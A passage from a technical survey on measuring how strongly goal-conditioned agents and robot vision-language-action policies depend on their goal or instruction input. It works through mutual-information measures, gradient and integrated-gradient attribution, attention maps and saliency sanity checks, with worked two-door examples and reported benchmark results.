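At the first step in the two-door room, the reader goes left with probability 1 if the goal is red, while its goal-averaged policy goes left half the time. The goal therefore provides log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit of information about the reader's action. For an agent that picks the commanded side 90% of the time, the figure is 0.9·log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits. For the lamp-follower, the two policies are identical, so every logarithm is zero and the goal provides 0 bits.

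After step one, the reader is on the left only if its goal is red, so the state already reveals the goal. I(A;G|S), computed strictly over ordinary episodes, is therefore zero from step two onward, even though the reader is still reading its goal. Strouse and colleagues avoid this by averaging over goals with their original probabilities in every state, as if someone drew a new goal there. With this method, the reader scores 1 bit at every step, and the first-step reader scores 1 bit at step one and zero afterward.

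The strict version is also useful because it measures how much each action newly reveals about the goal, rather than whether the agent still depends on its goal input, which is what redrawing the goal measures. The environment doesn't respond to the goal, so the strict values at each step, conditioned on everything that has happened so far, add up to the information the whole trajectory carries about the goal. For the reader, the sum is 1 + 0 + 0 + ... = 1 bit.

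### Scoring the two-door policies

Goal-outcome mutual information, I(G;D), uses the outcome, here the door D, instead of the action. The table gives its value in bits, first with a lamp that is independent of the goal, then with the training lamp, which matches the goal 95% of the time. The last column also uses the training lamp but compares only episodes with the same lamp color.

| Policy | Independent lamp | Training lamp | Training lamp, given its color |
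|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Inverter | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Obeys 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Lamp-follower | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lamp-follower's 0.71 bits are the misleading entry because they come entirely from the lamp. The lamp-follower even scores higher in this column than an agent that obeys nine out of ten commands.

Conditioning on the lamp removes the false reading but lowers the reader's score to 0.29 bits, because that is all the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the lamp is known. Dividing by this remaining uncertainty, H(G|S), would restore the reader's score to 1, but if the lamp were always right, H(G|S) would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. Drawing goals at random in each scene avoids both problems.

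Mutual information doesn't distinguish obeying a command from doing the opposite, so the reader and the inverter score the same in every column. With a random lamp, an agent that obeys 10% of commands scores 0.53 bits, the same as one that obeys 90%. The experimenter should therefore report the rate of faithful outcomes alongside the mutual information. Mutual information also isn't proportional to obedience. An agent that obeys 75% of the time is halfway between chance and perfect obedience but scores only 0.19 bits.

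### Codes that control outcomes without naming them

Skill discovery researchers use the mutual information between goals and outcomes as a training objective. They give the agent a random code instead of a goal and reward it for reaching states that reveal the code. An earlier paper, *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015), used empowerment, the maximum mutual information between a sequence of actions and the state it leads to. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) replaced the action sequence with an option, a policy that the agent follows until it decides to stop, and maximized the mutual information between the option and the final state.

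An example with three options illustrates the objective. The first option always leads to one state, while the second and third both lead to another. Choosing among the three equally gives 0.92 bits. Choosing the first option half the time gives 1 bit, the most possible, because the agent can reach only two distinct states. The score also depends on how often the experimenter gives each command. If 99% of commands were "red", even an agent that reads the commands would score only 0.08 bits.

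In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) gave the agent a code, drawn uniformly at random, at the start of each episode. A second network, the discriminator, tried to identify the code from the states the agent visited, and the agent earned more reward the better the discriminator did. Without any other reward, agents controlling simulated bodies learned to run forward and backward, hop and do flips, with a different code for each behavior.

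After such training, the code controls behavior, and the information between code and outcome is high by construction. But which code produces a backflip, for example, depends on how training happened to go, so the code doesn't command a particular outcome that the agent could follow or reverse. In the two-door room, the inverter and the reader would receive the same reward. Eysenbach and colleagues also point out that a slight difference between states is enough to tell two skills apart, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the outcomes differ in a way anyone would care about.

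### Estimating the information

If the actions are discrete and the policy gives their probabilities, the sum in the formula can be computed exactly at each state. The experimenter runs the policy once for each goal and computes the KL divergences. Only the average over states requires sampling.

Outcomes have to come from rollouts. If there are only a few possible outcomes, the experimenter can count them and calculate the mutual information from their frequencies. Fang and colleagues' 30 trials with three cans of corn give 0.79 bits out of a possible 1.58, because the robot often confused two of the cans.

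Estimates from counts are usually too high, because chance differences between rows look like information. For an agent that ignores its goal and picks outcomes at random, the average excess is approximately

(number of goals − 1) · (number of outcomes − 1) / (2N · ln 2) bits,

where N is the total number of runs. For the corn table this is 0.10 bits, much less than the measured 0.79. For ten goals and ten outcomes it is far worse. With five runs per goal, an agent choosing at random would appear to have about 1.2 bits of goal information, and even with fifty runs per goal it would appear to have 0.12.

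A shuffle test checks whether the measured mutual information between goals and outcomes could be due to chance. The experimenter keeps the outcomes fixed, randomly reassigns the goal labels among the runs, recomputes the mutual information, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real value exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the runs come from different scenes, the experimenter should shuffle labels only within each scene.

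Counting fails if the outcome is a full trajectory or an image, since no two are alike. The usual solution is to train a classifier q that guesses the goal from the outcome O. Gregor and colleagues use the inequality

I(G;O|s₀) ≥ H(G|s₀) + E[log₂ q(G|s₀,O)],

where s₀ is the starting state and E is the average over runs. *IR-VIC* (2019) writes the same bound more compactly as the average of log₂ [q(G|s₀,O)/p(G|s₀)], the factor by which seeing the outcome raises the probability the classifier gives to the true goal.

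The bound is closer to the true information when the classifier is better. Suppose a classifier is given the door the reader took and always assigns the right goal a probability of 90%. The bound is then 1 + log₂ 0.9 = 0.85 bits, below the true 1 bit. Applying the same classifier to the inverter gives 1 + log₂ 0.1 = −2.3 bits, a valid but useless lower bound, so the experimenter has to train a new classifier for each policy. The experimenter also has to score each classifier on runs it wasn't trained on, because the estimated bound can exceed the true value if the classifier has memorized the runs used to score it.

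### Continuous actions

Continuous robot actions pose a different problem, because mutual information measures whether the actions are distinguishable but does not measure how much they differ. A deterministic policy that moves the gripper 20 mm under one instruction and 15 mm under another scores 1 bit, the same as if the two movements went in opposite directions, because the action fully reveals the instruction in both cases.

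*ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mutual information between instructions and actions in VLAs. It samples several actions for each instruction, replaces each sample with a small Gaussian, and computes entropies from the smooth density they add up to. The width of the Gaussians determines how far apart two actions must be to count as different. If two instructions produce movements 5 mm apart, a width of 1 mm gives 0.97 bits and a width of 10 mm gives 0.04. Estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same width, and the width should reflect how large a movement matters for the task.

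They use the estimate to predict where a robot will fail when the instruction changes partway through a task. Their direct measure, the steerability score, is the average success rate after switches at sampled moments. On LIBERO's Goal suite, the score was 0.25 for OpenVLA-OFT, 0.30 for MolmoACT and 0.40 for π0.5, though all three succeed over 90% of the time without a switch. The information estimate correlated with this score at r = 0.74 across models and training methods, and at more than 0.9 among versions of π0.5. The comparison included checkpoints from different stages of training, so part of the correlation may come from policies improving in several ways at once. The estimate needs no rollouts after the switch, while the direct measure needs ten for every combination of state and instruction.

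They also give a theoretical reason for the link. When two instructions are equally likely, the mutual information between instruction and action in state s equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two action distributions, which is their average KL divergence from their midpoint. If the total variation distance between the distributions is at least ε, the information is at least ε²/2 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). For the agent that obeys 90% of the time, ε is 0.8, so the information must be at least 0.46 bits, and it is actually 0.53. So if following both instructions requires action distributions at least ε apart, and the information is below ε²/2 nats, the robot can't be following both.

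### When actions and outcomes come apart

That argument assumes that following the new instruction requires a different action right away, which isn't always true. A robot should reach for a bowl in the same way whether it has to put the bowl on the plate or on the stove. Its next action then carries no information about the destination, yet the robot may deliver the bowl correctly every time.

The two-door room shows how much the measures can differ. The *late chooser* stays on the left for nine steps and reads its goal only at the tenth. Another policy, described earlier, follows its goal for three steps and then follows the lamp. The table shows the action information averaged over the ten steps, with the goal redrawn in each state and the lamp set at random.

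| Policy | Action information per step | Outcome information |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1 | 1 |
| Late chooser | 0.1 | 1 |
| First-step reader | 0.1 | 1 |
| Obeys for three steps, then follows the lamp | 0.3 | 0 |
| Lamp-follower | 0 | 0 |

The policy that follows its goal for three steps has three times as much action information as the late chooser, but its goal does not affect which door it takes. Averages over steps also do not distinguish the late chooser from the first-step reader, although the two respond very differently to a switch at step five. Plotting the information at each step does distinguish them.

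Eysenbach and colleagues use an objective that increases the mutual information between the skill code and states, while decreasing the mutual information between the code and actions given the state. They want states to identify the skill because an outside observer can't see an action that changes nothing. For example, an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm squeezes a cup if the cup doesn't move.

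In a grid world, the best solution provably divides the squares evenly among the codes, and each skill wanders at random over its own share. The square then identifies the code completely, so the mutual information between code and state is at its maximum. For the same reason, the strict action information, I(A;Z|S), where Z is the code, is zero, since the code adds nothing once the square is known. An analyst who computed only this quantity might conclude that the policy ignores its code, even though the code determines which squares it visits.

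Randomness in the environment can separate the measures in the other direction. In the earlier lottery version of the room, a command to earn either 3 or 1 determines which door the agent chooses, so the action carries one bit of information about the command. Blue pays nothing three times out of four, but a payoff of 0 or 3 can only come from blue. The payoff therefore also carries one bit about the command, even though the agent usually fails when told to earn 3. If blue instead paid 1 three times out of four, the payoff would carry only 0.14 bits, although the agent's actions would be the same.

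### Information in the data and in the policy

An agent trained by imitation can learn to use its goal only from data where the goal says something about the action. Lian and colleagues express this limit for images v, instructions ℓ and actions a as

I(ℓ;a|v) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|a,v) ≤ H(ℓ|v).

An action can't provide more information about the instruction than the image leaves uncertain, because entropy can't be negative. We can calculate this limit for the first image of an episode from how LIBERO pairs scenes with tasks. It is 0 bits for the Spatial and Object suites, about 0.2 bits for Long, where two of the ten tasks share a scene, and 3.32 bits for Goal.

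Xu, Zhu and colleagues derived the same limit slightly earlier in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and connected it to the training loss. If H(ℓ|v) is at most ε, the best policy that sees only images has a loss at most ε above that of the best policy that also reads instructions. In the two-door room with its training lamp, ε is 0.29 bits, so a learner can lower its loss by at most 0.29 bits by reading the goal.

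The limit also shrinks during an episode. Once the arm is close to the stove, the image usually reveals that the task involves the stove, even in LIBERO's Goal suite. In the reader's own demonstrations, recorded with the lamp off, the goal adds 1 bit of information at step one and none in the next nine steps, because the side the agent is on already shows where it is going. A learner can copy these demonstrations perfectly by reading the goal only at the first step, which helps explain why robots trained on ordinary demonstrations respond so badly when the goal switches late in an episode.

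The inequality doesn't support Lian and colleagues' further claim that when the image determines the instruction, the model can't learn any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image provides. It describes pairs of images and instructions as they occur in the data. An experimenter can present a pair that never occurred, and the data don't constrain what the network does then. In LIBERO's Object scenes the limit is zero, but π0.5 did the default task less often when told to move a different object. It may have learned to respond to object names in pretraining or from the other suites.

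To measure the mutual information between goals and a trained policy's actions, the experimenter has to choose the goals independently of the scene. If k feasible goals are equally likely, this information is at most log₂ k bits, regardless of the training data.

The reward that Lian and colleagues add to training in LangForce is the log-likelihood ratio

log [π(a|v,ℓ) / p(a|v)] = log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v).

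Its average is the mutual information. To compute the two parts, the method inserts 64 trainable tokens that collect what the network needs to choose an action. The network processes its input from left to right, so the tokens can't use information from the instruction in the pass where they come before it, but they can in the pass where they come after it. On SimplerEnv, a simulated test of policies trained on real robot data, the success rate rose from 55.2% for the same base model to 66.5%.

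The inequality limits this reward too. Where the image fully determines the instruction, the exact ratio averages zero over the training data, and no policy can raise it. Any gain must therefore come from scenes where the image leaves some uncertainty about the instruction, or from the approximations used to estimate the two terms. The data behind the SimplerEnv result did leave some uncertainty, since a network trained on images alone ended with a higher action loss (0.13) than one given the instructions (0.08). The rise in success doesn't measure information, because better motor skill could also produce it.

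An agent can also lose goal information when it compresses its goal. Some agents use one network to turn the goal G into a short code Z and another to act on that code. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, measure the loss as I(A;G|S,Z), the information G provides about the optimal action A beyond what the state S and the code Z already provide. They prove that training the second network cannot recover this information.

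Hyeon and colleagues give the example of an agent on a line of whole numbers that can step left or right. A code that stores only the distance to the goal is enough to calculate each position's exact value. But a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right get the same code. If both are equally likely, the code loses the 1 bit of information that the goal contains about the right action. On OGBench tasks with cubes, they gave policies ideal intermediate goals and found that codes trained to predict value led to much lower success than codes trained along with the actions. Strengthening the goal input's effect on the policy wouldn't help an agent whose code has already lost the direction.

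### Why distant goals teach less

Hindsight relabeling, which trains an agent as if a state it later reached had been its goal, lets the designer choose how far ahead that state should be. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, prove that the relabeled goal can't become more informative about the current action as this distance grows. For two distances k < k′,

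I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊ₖ | Sₜ) ≥ I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊ₖ′ | Sₜ).

The proof writes the information that both future states together provide about the action as a sum in two ways. The first sum is I(Aₜ;Sₜ₊ₖ|Sₜ), the information from the nearer state, plus whatever the farther state adds. The farther state adds nothing, because the action can influence it only through the nearer one. The second sum is I(Aₜ;Sₜ₊ₖ′|Sₜ), the information from the farther state, plus whatever the nearer state adds, which can't be negative. The two sums are equal, so I(Aₜ;Sₜ₊ₖ|Sₜ) is at least as large as I(Aₜ;Sₜ₊ₖ′|Sₜ).

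Suppose an agent in a corridor picks a side at random in its first step, then switches sides with 10% probability at each later step. The relabeled goal is the side it is on after k steps.

| Distance to the relabeled goal | Information about the first action |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 bit |
| 2 steps | 0.53 bits |
| 5 steps | 0.12 bits |
| 10 steps | 0.01 bits |

When different sequences of actions lead to the same state, that state doesn't show which sequence was taken. If a robot arranges three cubes in random order, the state after the first move shows which cube it moved first, but the finished arrangement is the same for all six orders. A goal that shows only the finished arrangement therefore gives no information about which cube to pick up next.

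The theorem assumes that whoever produced the data chose each action from the current state alone. A human operator with a plan violates this assumption. If the operator briefly points the gripper toward the intended door, returns it to the center and only later goes through that door, the early gesture can be inferred from the distant outcome but not from the states in between. Training also usually mixes goals at several distances, in which case the proof shows only that an upper bound on the information falls as the mixture shifts toward distant goals.

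To test the effect on performance, Zhou and colleagues varied how far away goals were in training while keeping the task and the test goals the same. In testing, a planner with perfect knowledge of the task gave each policy a series of intermediate goals a fixed number of steps ahead. The main comparison covered four OGBench environments in which a robot arm manipulates cubes and other objects, with three training runs each.

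Policies trained by imitation got much worse at reaching nearby goals as their training goals became more distant. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less, and how much depended on the training objective. The researchers also replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the training goals with unrelated states from the data, which carry no information about the action, and every type of policy got worse. A gradient-based measure of sensitivity to the goal also fell in these experiments.

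A second theorem helps explain why imitation and reinforcement learning differ. It puts an upper limit on the average distance between the policy that training aims for and the goal-blind policy that best describes the data. The limit is the sum of the action-goal information and a term for how much the estimated values of the available actions differ. Imitation has only the first term, while reinforcement learning has both. But the second term also shrinks as the goal gets farther away. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.99 per step, wasting one step reduces the discounted return by 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away and by 0.0037 when it is 100 steps away.

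The experiments show that distant training goals can damage a skill the agent would otherwise have, and lost information is a plausible cause. Another possible cause is that the policy gets less practice at what the test measures, because a training set with more distant or unrelated goals has fewer nearby ones. Adding distant goals while keeping the number of nearby examples constant would separate the two. Some mixtures that included distant goals performed well as long as most goals were close, so the results don't support a simple rule that closer goals are better.

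## Gradient and attention attribution to the goal input

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a single decision, whereas swaps, ablations and mutual information all require running the policy with more than one goal input. Some attribution methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the action is to each input, and others use the network's attention weights. Both take little compute, but neither directly measures what happens when the goal input changes.

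### The goal Jacobian

The goal Jacobian, ∂a/∂g, is a table of slopes. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the action a changes when one component of the goal g changes slightly and the state s stays fixed. The state Jacobian, ∂a/∂s, contains the same slopes for the state. The goal's share of the total is

‖∂a/∂g‖ / (‖∂a/∂g‖ + ‖∂a/∂s‖),

where ‖·‖ measures overall size, for example by adding up the absolute values of all entries.

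Suppose a gripper moves along a line with velocity a = 0.2(g − s), where g is the target position and s is the gripper's position, both in meters. The slopes of a with respect to g and s are 0.2 and −0.2, so the goal's share of the total slope magnitude is 50%. The gripper always reaches its target. The goal's share is still only 50% because the velocity needed to get there also depends on the gripper's current position.

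The share also depends on the units and number of inputs. If the goal arrives in centimeters while the state stays in meters, the same gripper has a goal slope of 0.002 and a goal share of 1%. A hundred extra sensor readings with slopes of 0.004 each would add 0.4 to the state's total and lower the original share from 50% to 25%. A single share therefore means little, but it is reasonable to compare shares between policies that receive the same inputs in the same units.

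### When a small change of goal isn't enough

A gradient describes how behavior responds to a small change in the goal, but a goal command usually changes by a large step. Suppose a policy for the two-door room chooses the red door with probability σ(20g), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the goal g is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The slope of this probability with respect to g is 20·σ(20g)·(1 − σ(20g)).

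| Goal g | Probability of red | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (blue) | 0.000000002 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0 (never commanded) | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 (red) | 0.999999998 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

Swapping the goal reverses the policy's choice almost every time, yet the gradient is close to zero under both commands. This happens because the function has saturated, so it is flat at the goals anyone would give and steep only between them. Here, the experimenter could avoid the problem by taking the gradient of the log-odds of red, which equal 20g and so have a slope of 20 everywhere. But networks can also saturate in their inner layers, and choosing a different output doesn't fix that.

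Gradients can also exaggerate the goal's influence. If a gripper's position in millimeters contains the term 0.001·sin(10,000g), the term's slope reaches 10, but changing the goal can move the gripper at most 0.002 mm through that term. The size of a gradient also does not show its direction, so the inverter scores the same as the reader.

Written instructions add another difficulty, because words don't vary continuously. Researchers take the gradient with respect to the vectors that represent the words, but a small step away from the vector for "red" usually leads to a vector that doesn't represent any word.

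### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by collecting gradients along a path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. For an output F, the attribution to input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the saturated example, moving from blue to red crosses the steep part of the curve, so the goal gets an attribution of 1.

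In practice, a program adds up gradients at evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, F(x) − F(x′), and they recommend checking that it does. In our example, 20 points give 1.00 but three give 0.03, because none of the three falls where F is steep.

Integrated gradients also give the same attributions when the input's units change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of a model built for Fahrenheit and then adjusted to Celsius. The slope per degree is larger in Celsius, but there are proportionally fewer degrees between baseline and input, so the attributions stay the same.

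But the result depends on the baseline. For the red command in the saturated example, three baselines give very different attributions:

| Baseline goal | Attribution to the goal |
|---|---|
| −1 (blue) | 1.00 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives a near-zero output and contains no signal, such as a black image. For text they use vectors of zeros, which they acknowledge aren't a valid input. Choosing a blank for goal ablation presents the same difficulty.

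If only the goal differs between the input and the baseline, completeness implies that the goal's total attribution is F(s,g) − F(s,g′), which is exactly the effect on that output of swapping the goal. The experimenter could get this number from two ordinary runs of the network, without gradients. Integrated gradients also divide the total among the parts of the goal, such as the words of an instruction. Sundararajan and colleagues used this method on a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

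If the state changes along with the goal, dividing the credit between them requires a further choice. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, a goal signal of 1 and a lamp signal of 3, and both are 0 in the baseline. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the goal signal, although setting either signal to 0 would reduce the output to 0. A method from economics averages over the orders in which the inputs could change and gives each half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. They prove that the straight-line path used by integrated gradients is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the type of method in advance.

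*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) adapts path gradients to agents that follow written directions. These agents generate their actions as a sequence of tokens, so the method holds that sequence fixed and measures how much each input token contributes to the model's support for it. The paper also tests the directions more directly, by deleting words or replacing them with their opposites and measuring how the agent's movements change. Replacing "left" with "right" is a goal swap, and its effect can't be masked by saturation because it is measured without gradients.

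### Goal gradients and distant training goals

Zhou and colleagues proved that more distant relabeled goals can't provide more information about the current action. They also measured how trained policies respond to their goals by computing the goal's share of the total gradient for 1,024 state-goal pairs at each of several distances. They then compared policies trained on nearer goals with policies trained on more distant ones.

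The goal's share fell as training goals became more distant, with both imitation and reinforcement learning and with two ways of representing the action distribution. It fell most for imitation. It also fell when the researchers replaced some training goals with unrelated states. The policies became less sensitive even to nearby goals, so the change doesn't just reflect that a distant goal has less bearing on the next movement. The policies had the same inputs, units and test goals, so the usual objections to comparing shares mostly don't apply. But a falling share can result from a weaker response to the goal, a stronger response to the state, or both.

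Zhou and colleagues state that the Jacobian doesn't estimate action-goal mutual information. The two are related for nearby goals, because if the policy adds Gaussian noise with fixed variance σ² to its action, a small change δ in the goal shifts the action distribution by a KL divergence of ‖(∂a/∂g)δ‖²/(2σ²). But mutual information compares the actions across all the goals the experimenter might command. In the saturated example, it is almost exactly 1 bit, although the gradient is close to zero at both commands.

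### Copying a teacher's sensitivity

To test whether sensitivity affects performance, Zhou and colleagues developed a training method called Sobolev bootstrapping. It works in three steps:

1. Train a teacher policy only on nearby goals, such as states up to 10 steps ahead in the cube tasks.
2. Train a student on distant goals. At each state, the student copies the action that the teacher would take toward a promising waypoint. An existing method, SAW, already does this.
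3. Add a penalty for the squared difference between the student's state Jacobian and the teacher's.

The student therefore learns both what the teacher does and how the teacher's action would change if the state were slightly different. The penalty covers only the state Jacobian, because the teacher's goal is a nearby waypoint while the student's is the final destination. Yet the student's response to its goal also became stronger in absolute terms. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the penalty stops the student from learning to use the state alone.

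The method was tested in 16 environments from OGBench, the goal-reaching benchmark. Its success rate was higher than SAW's in 13 environments, the same in one and one or two points lower in the other two. It averaged 64%, compared with 56% for SAW. A simpler penalty, which pushes all of the student's state slopes toward zero, was also tested in four environments. The table gives success rates.

| Environment | SAW | SAW with simple penalty | SAW with copied state Jacobian |
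|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ant maze | 73% | 72% | 87% |
| Two cubes | 40% | 47% | 57% |
| Three cubes | 4% | 5% | 30% |
| Scene with several objects | 63% | 69% | 74% |

The researchers changed the policy's sensitivity and success rose, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They also tested whether the teacher's smaller network was responsible by giving the teacher the same design as the student. Most of the gains on cubes and other objects remained, but success in the largest humanoid maze was 35%, no better than SAW.

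The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the goal. It changed the state Jacobian directly, and the stronger response to the goal was a side effect. The student also learned which parts of the state matter. In a rollout with three cubes, its state sensitivity concentrated on the cube it had to move next, while SAW's was spread over all three. On tasks where the robot had to move only one of three cubes, success rose from 18% to 74%. Ignoring the other cubes could explain much of that gain even without a stronger response to the goal. The small effect of the simple penalty also suggests that the pattern of sensitivities matters more than their total size.

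Adding the penalty to another method, RIS, gave mixed results. Success rose from 21% to 47% in the large humanoid maze but fell from 81% to 59% with a single cube. The evidence supports the claim that copying state sensitivities affects performance, but only suggests that it does so by increasing goal sensitivity. A more direct test would change the goal Jacobian while holding the state Jacobian fixed, then swap goals and measure whether the policy follows the new goal more often.

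### Attention maps

Many policies are transformers, networks that process their input as tokens, such as words and patches of an image. In each attention layer, a token has a query vector q, and every token it can draw on has a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight on token j is

wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d),

where d is the length of the vectors. The layer then passes on the weighted sum Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. To make an attention map, researchers average the weights over the heads, as *ATA* (2026) describes, and display them over the image or the words.

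*DERAIL* used such maps to study why robots fail when their instruction changes partway through a task. The experimenters kept the image and the robot's position fixed, changed only the instruction, and measured attention in the last layer of OpenVLA-OFT's language model, from the action positions to the image. In one example, the robot had been moving toward the cream cheese when the instruction changed to the wine bottle. Attention stayed mainly on the gripper and the cheese. The reverse switch gave a similar result.

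They also measured how much of the attention moved when the instruction changed, using the total variation distance between the attention maps before and after the change. They tested all 12 switches between four tasks, both at the start of the episode and 24 steps into the old task.

| Camera | Attention moved at the start | Attention moved at step 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| Wrist | 16.2% | 7.4% |

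The movement was smaller at step 24 for every switch and both cameras. But the 12 comparisons aren't independent, because they come from one starting arrangement and four partial trajectories.

The four tasks come from LIBERO's Goal suite, where OpenVLA-OFT's 98% success rate shows that it uses the instruction. Yet changing the instruction at the start shifts only about 16% of its image attention, so the goal can have near-complete control over behavior even when attention changes little. Attention on the old target is also ambiguous, because a robot moving away from a bottle still has to locate the bottle to avoid knocking it over.

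In Xu and colleagues' work on APT, the attention maps changed with the instruction. With the image fixed, APT's attention concentrated more clearly on whichever of four objects the command named than the original vision-language model's did. Xu and colleagues call this evidence qualitative and measure instruction following separately, from the robot's behavior. With unseen objects and surroundings, APT followed the instruction in 82% of trials, compared with 62% for π0.5. These rates include trials in which the robot followed the instruction but didn't finish the task.

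### Does attention explain the action?

Researchers often use attention to judge which type of input a policy relies on. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (2026) uses the share of attention that action tokens give to images and words to infer which the model prioritizes. Using a related measure, *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that instruction tokens contributed less than the dominant image or robot-state inputs in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

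Such totals depend on the number of tokens. If 500 image patches and 20 words all received equal attention, the words would get only about 4%. A single word can also determine the task even if it receives little attention.

A second problem is that a head's output depends on the tokens' value vectors as well as the attention weights. A token with 90% of the attention contributes nothing if its value vector is zero, and moving attention between two tokens with equal value vectors doesn't change the output. Since the attention weights must add up to 1, they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Some tokens collect attention for this reason and are known as attention sinks. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) found that, in the examples shown, action networks initialized from pretrained weights gave the instruction several times more attention than randomly initialized ones,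 mostly on the nouns that name the task. But it cautions that some of the token-level pattern may come from attention sinks or the boundaries of the prompt.

Attention is also only one of the routes by which information moves through a network. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 about networks that combine attention with a memory. It applies to transformers too, because the action positions may have already received information from the instruction in earlier layers. Low attention to the instruction's words in a late layer therefore doesn't show that the instruction had little effect.

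Attention weights may still matter. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) tested them in a world-action model by copying parts of the attention calculation from a run with a different instruction. Copying the keys, which help set the weights, switched the behavior to match the other instruction in 28 of 36 cases. Copying the values never did, although it disturbed the layers' output by a similar amount. In this model, then, the instruction acted mainly by changing the attention weights.

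But the amount of attention was a poor indicator of where this happened. The instruction had nearly all its measured effect in layers 1 to 10, while attention to it peaked in layers 24 to 28, where the effect was negligible. *DERAIL*'s maps come from the last layer of a different model, so this result doesn't refute them, but it does raise the question of which layer to use. Attention weights can help cause an action, but an experimenter has to change them to find out whether they do.

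### Sanity checks and counterfactual tests

Saliency maps, which are heatmaps of important inputs, can look convincing even when they have little to do with what a network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, and the other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. A map that stays the same after either change can't explain what the network learned.

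On image classifiers, plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. With random weights, the signs of the attributions changed and their correlation with the original map soon fell to zero, but the outline of a bird was still visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which preserves the picture's structure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later confirmed that methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to randomized weights.

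The same check is easy to apply to a goal input. If an untrained copy of a policy has a goal share of 30%, a share of 30% after training is no evidence that the policy learned to use its goal. Passing the check isn't enough, though, because plain gradients pass it but still miss the goal's effect in a saturated policy.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined saliency maps for agents that play Atari games. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence, and none of those three was among the 21 based on gradients or the nine based on attention. They then tested three hypotheses of their own by changing the state of the game.

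- **Breakout:** The map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent aims at such tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlight didn't reliably move with the gap.
- **Amidar, the score:** The displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. Altering it in four ways reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency pattern hardly changed.
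- **Amidar, the enemies:** Nearby enemies seemed more salient to people watching. Measurements found almost no relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on it.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. For example, the map for Amidar correctly identified the score as an input that affected the agent, which few people would have suspected, but it couldn't show how the agent used the score. These agents had no goal input, but attribution to a goal input has the same limitation. A high attribution to the word "red" doesn't show whether the agent goes to the red door, avoids it or only needs some word in that position before it moves.

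### Screening states before a swap

Attribution is most useful for deciding where to run more demanding tests. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) computed the ratio of text gradients to image gradients at each step of a VLA's movements. Translating the instruction from English into another language tended to change the network's representation of the action most at steps with a high ratio. This suggests that the ratio can help identify steps worth testing, although a change in representation may not change the outcome.

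An experimenter who already has two goals to compare can run the policy on the same state with each goal and compare the actions. This takes about as much compute as a gradient, and saturation doesn't distort the result. Gradients save time when the goal has many parts. For example, changing each of 50 goal components separately in 1,000 states requires 51,000 runs of the network, including one unchanged run per state. Computing the gradients of a seven-part action with respect to all 50 components requires 1,000 runs and 7,000 backward passes. Attribution patching, a method for finding goal signals inside a network, likewise uses gradients in place of separate runs, but applies them to internal activations.

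The experimenter should then swap goals in random samples of high-scoring and low-scoring states, because saturation can give a low score to states where the goal has complete control. If swaps change the outcome in 40 of 50 high-scoring states and 5 of 50 low-scoring ones, the score predicts well where swaps will change the outcome in the remaining states. If the counts are 40 and 38, the score barely separates the two groups, and the experimenter should choose states at random instead.

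## Tracing the goal signal inside the network

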